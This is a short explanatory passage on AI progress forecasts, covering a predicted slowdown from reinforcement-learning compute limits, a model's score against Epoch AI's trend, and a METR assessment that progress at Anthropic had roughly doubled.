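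A later forecast of a slowdown has not come true so far. *METR Time Horizons*, an early 2026 forum post, argued that fast growth would end in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of training compute and companies could no longer scale it up cheaply. Epoch AI had made a similar argument about compute in 2025. But Astra scored 166, slightly above the 165.3 expected at its release date from Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models. METR's time horizon can't show whether growth has slowed, because the best models are now at or beyond the limit of its tasks.

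Progress may even be speeding up again. Globaia reports that after an independent assessment in November 2026, METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. METR relied partly on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models, and admitted that the public had to trust its judgement more than would be ideal.
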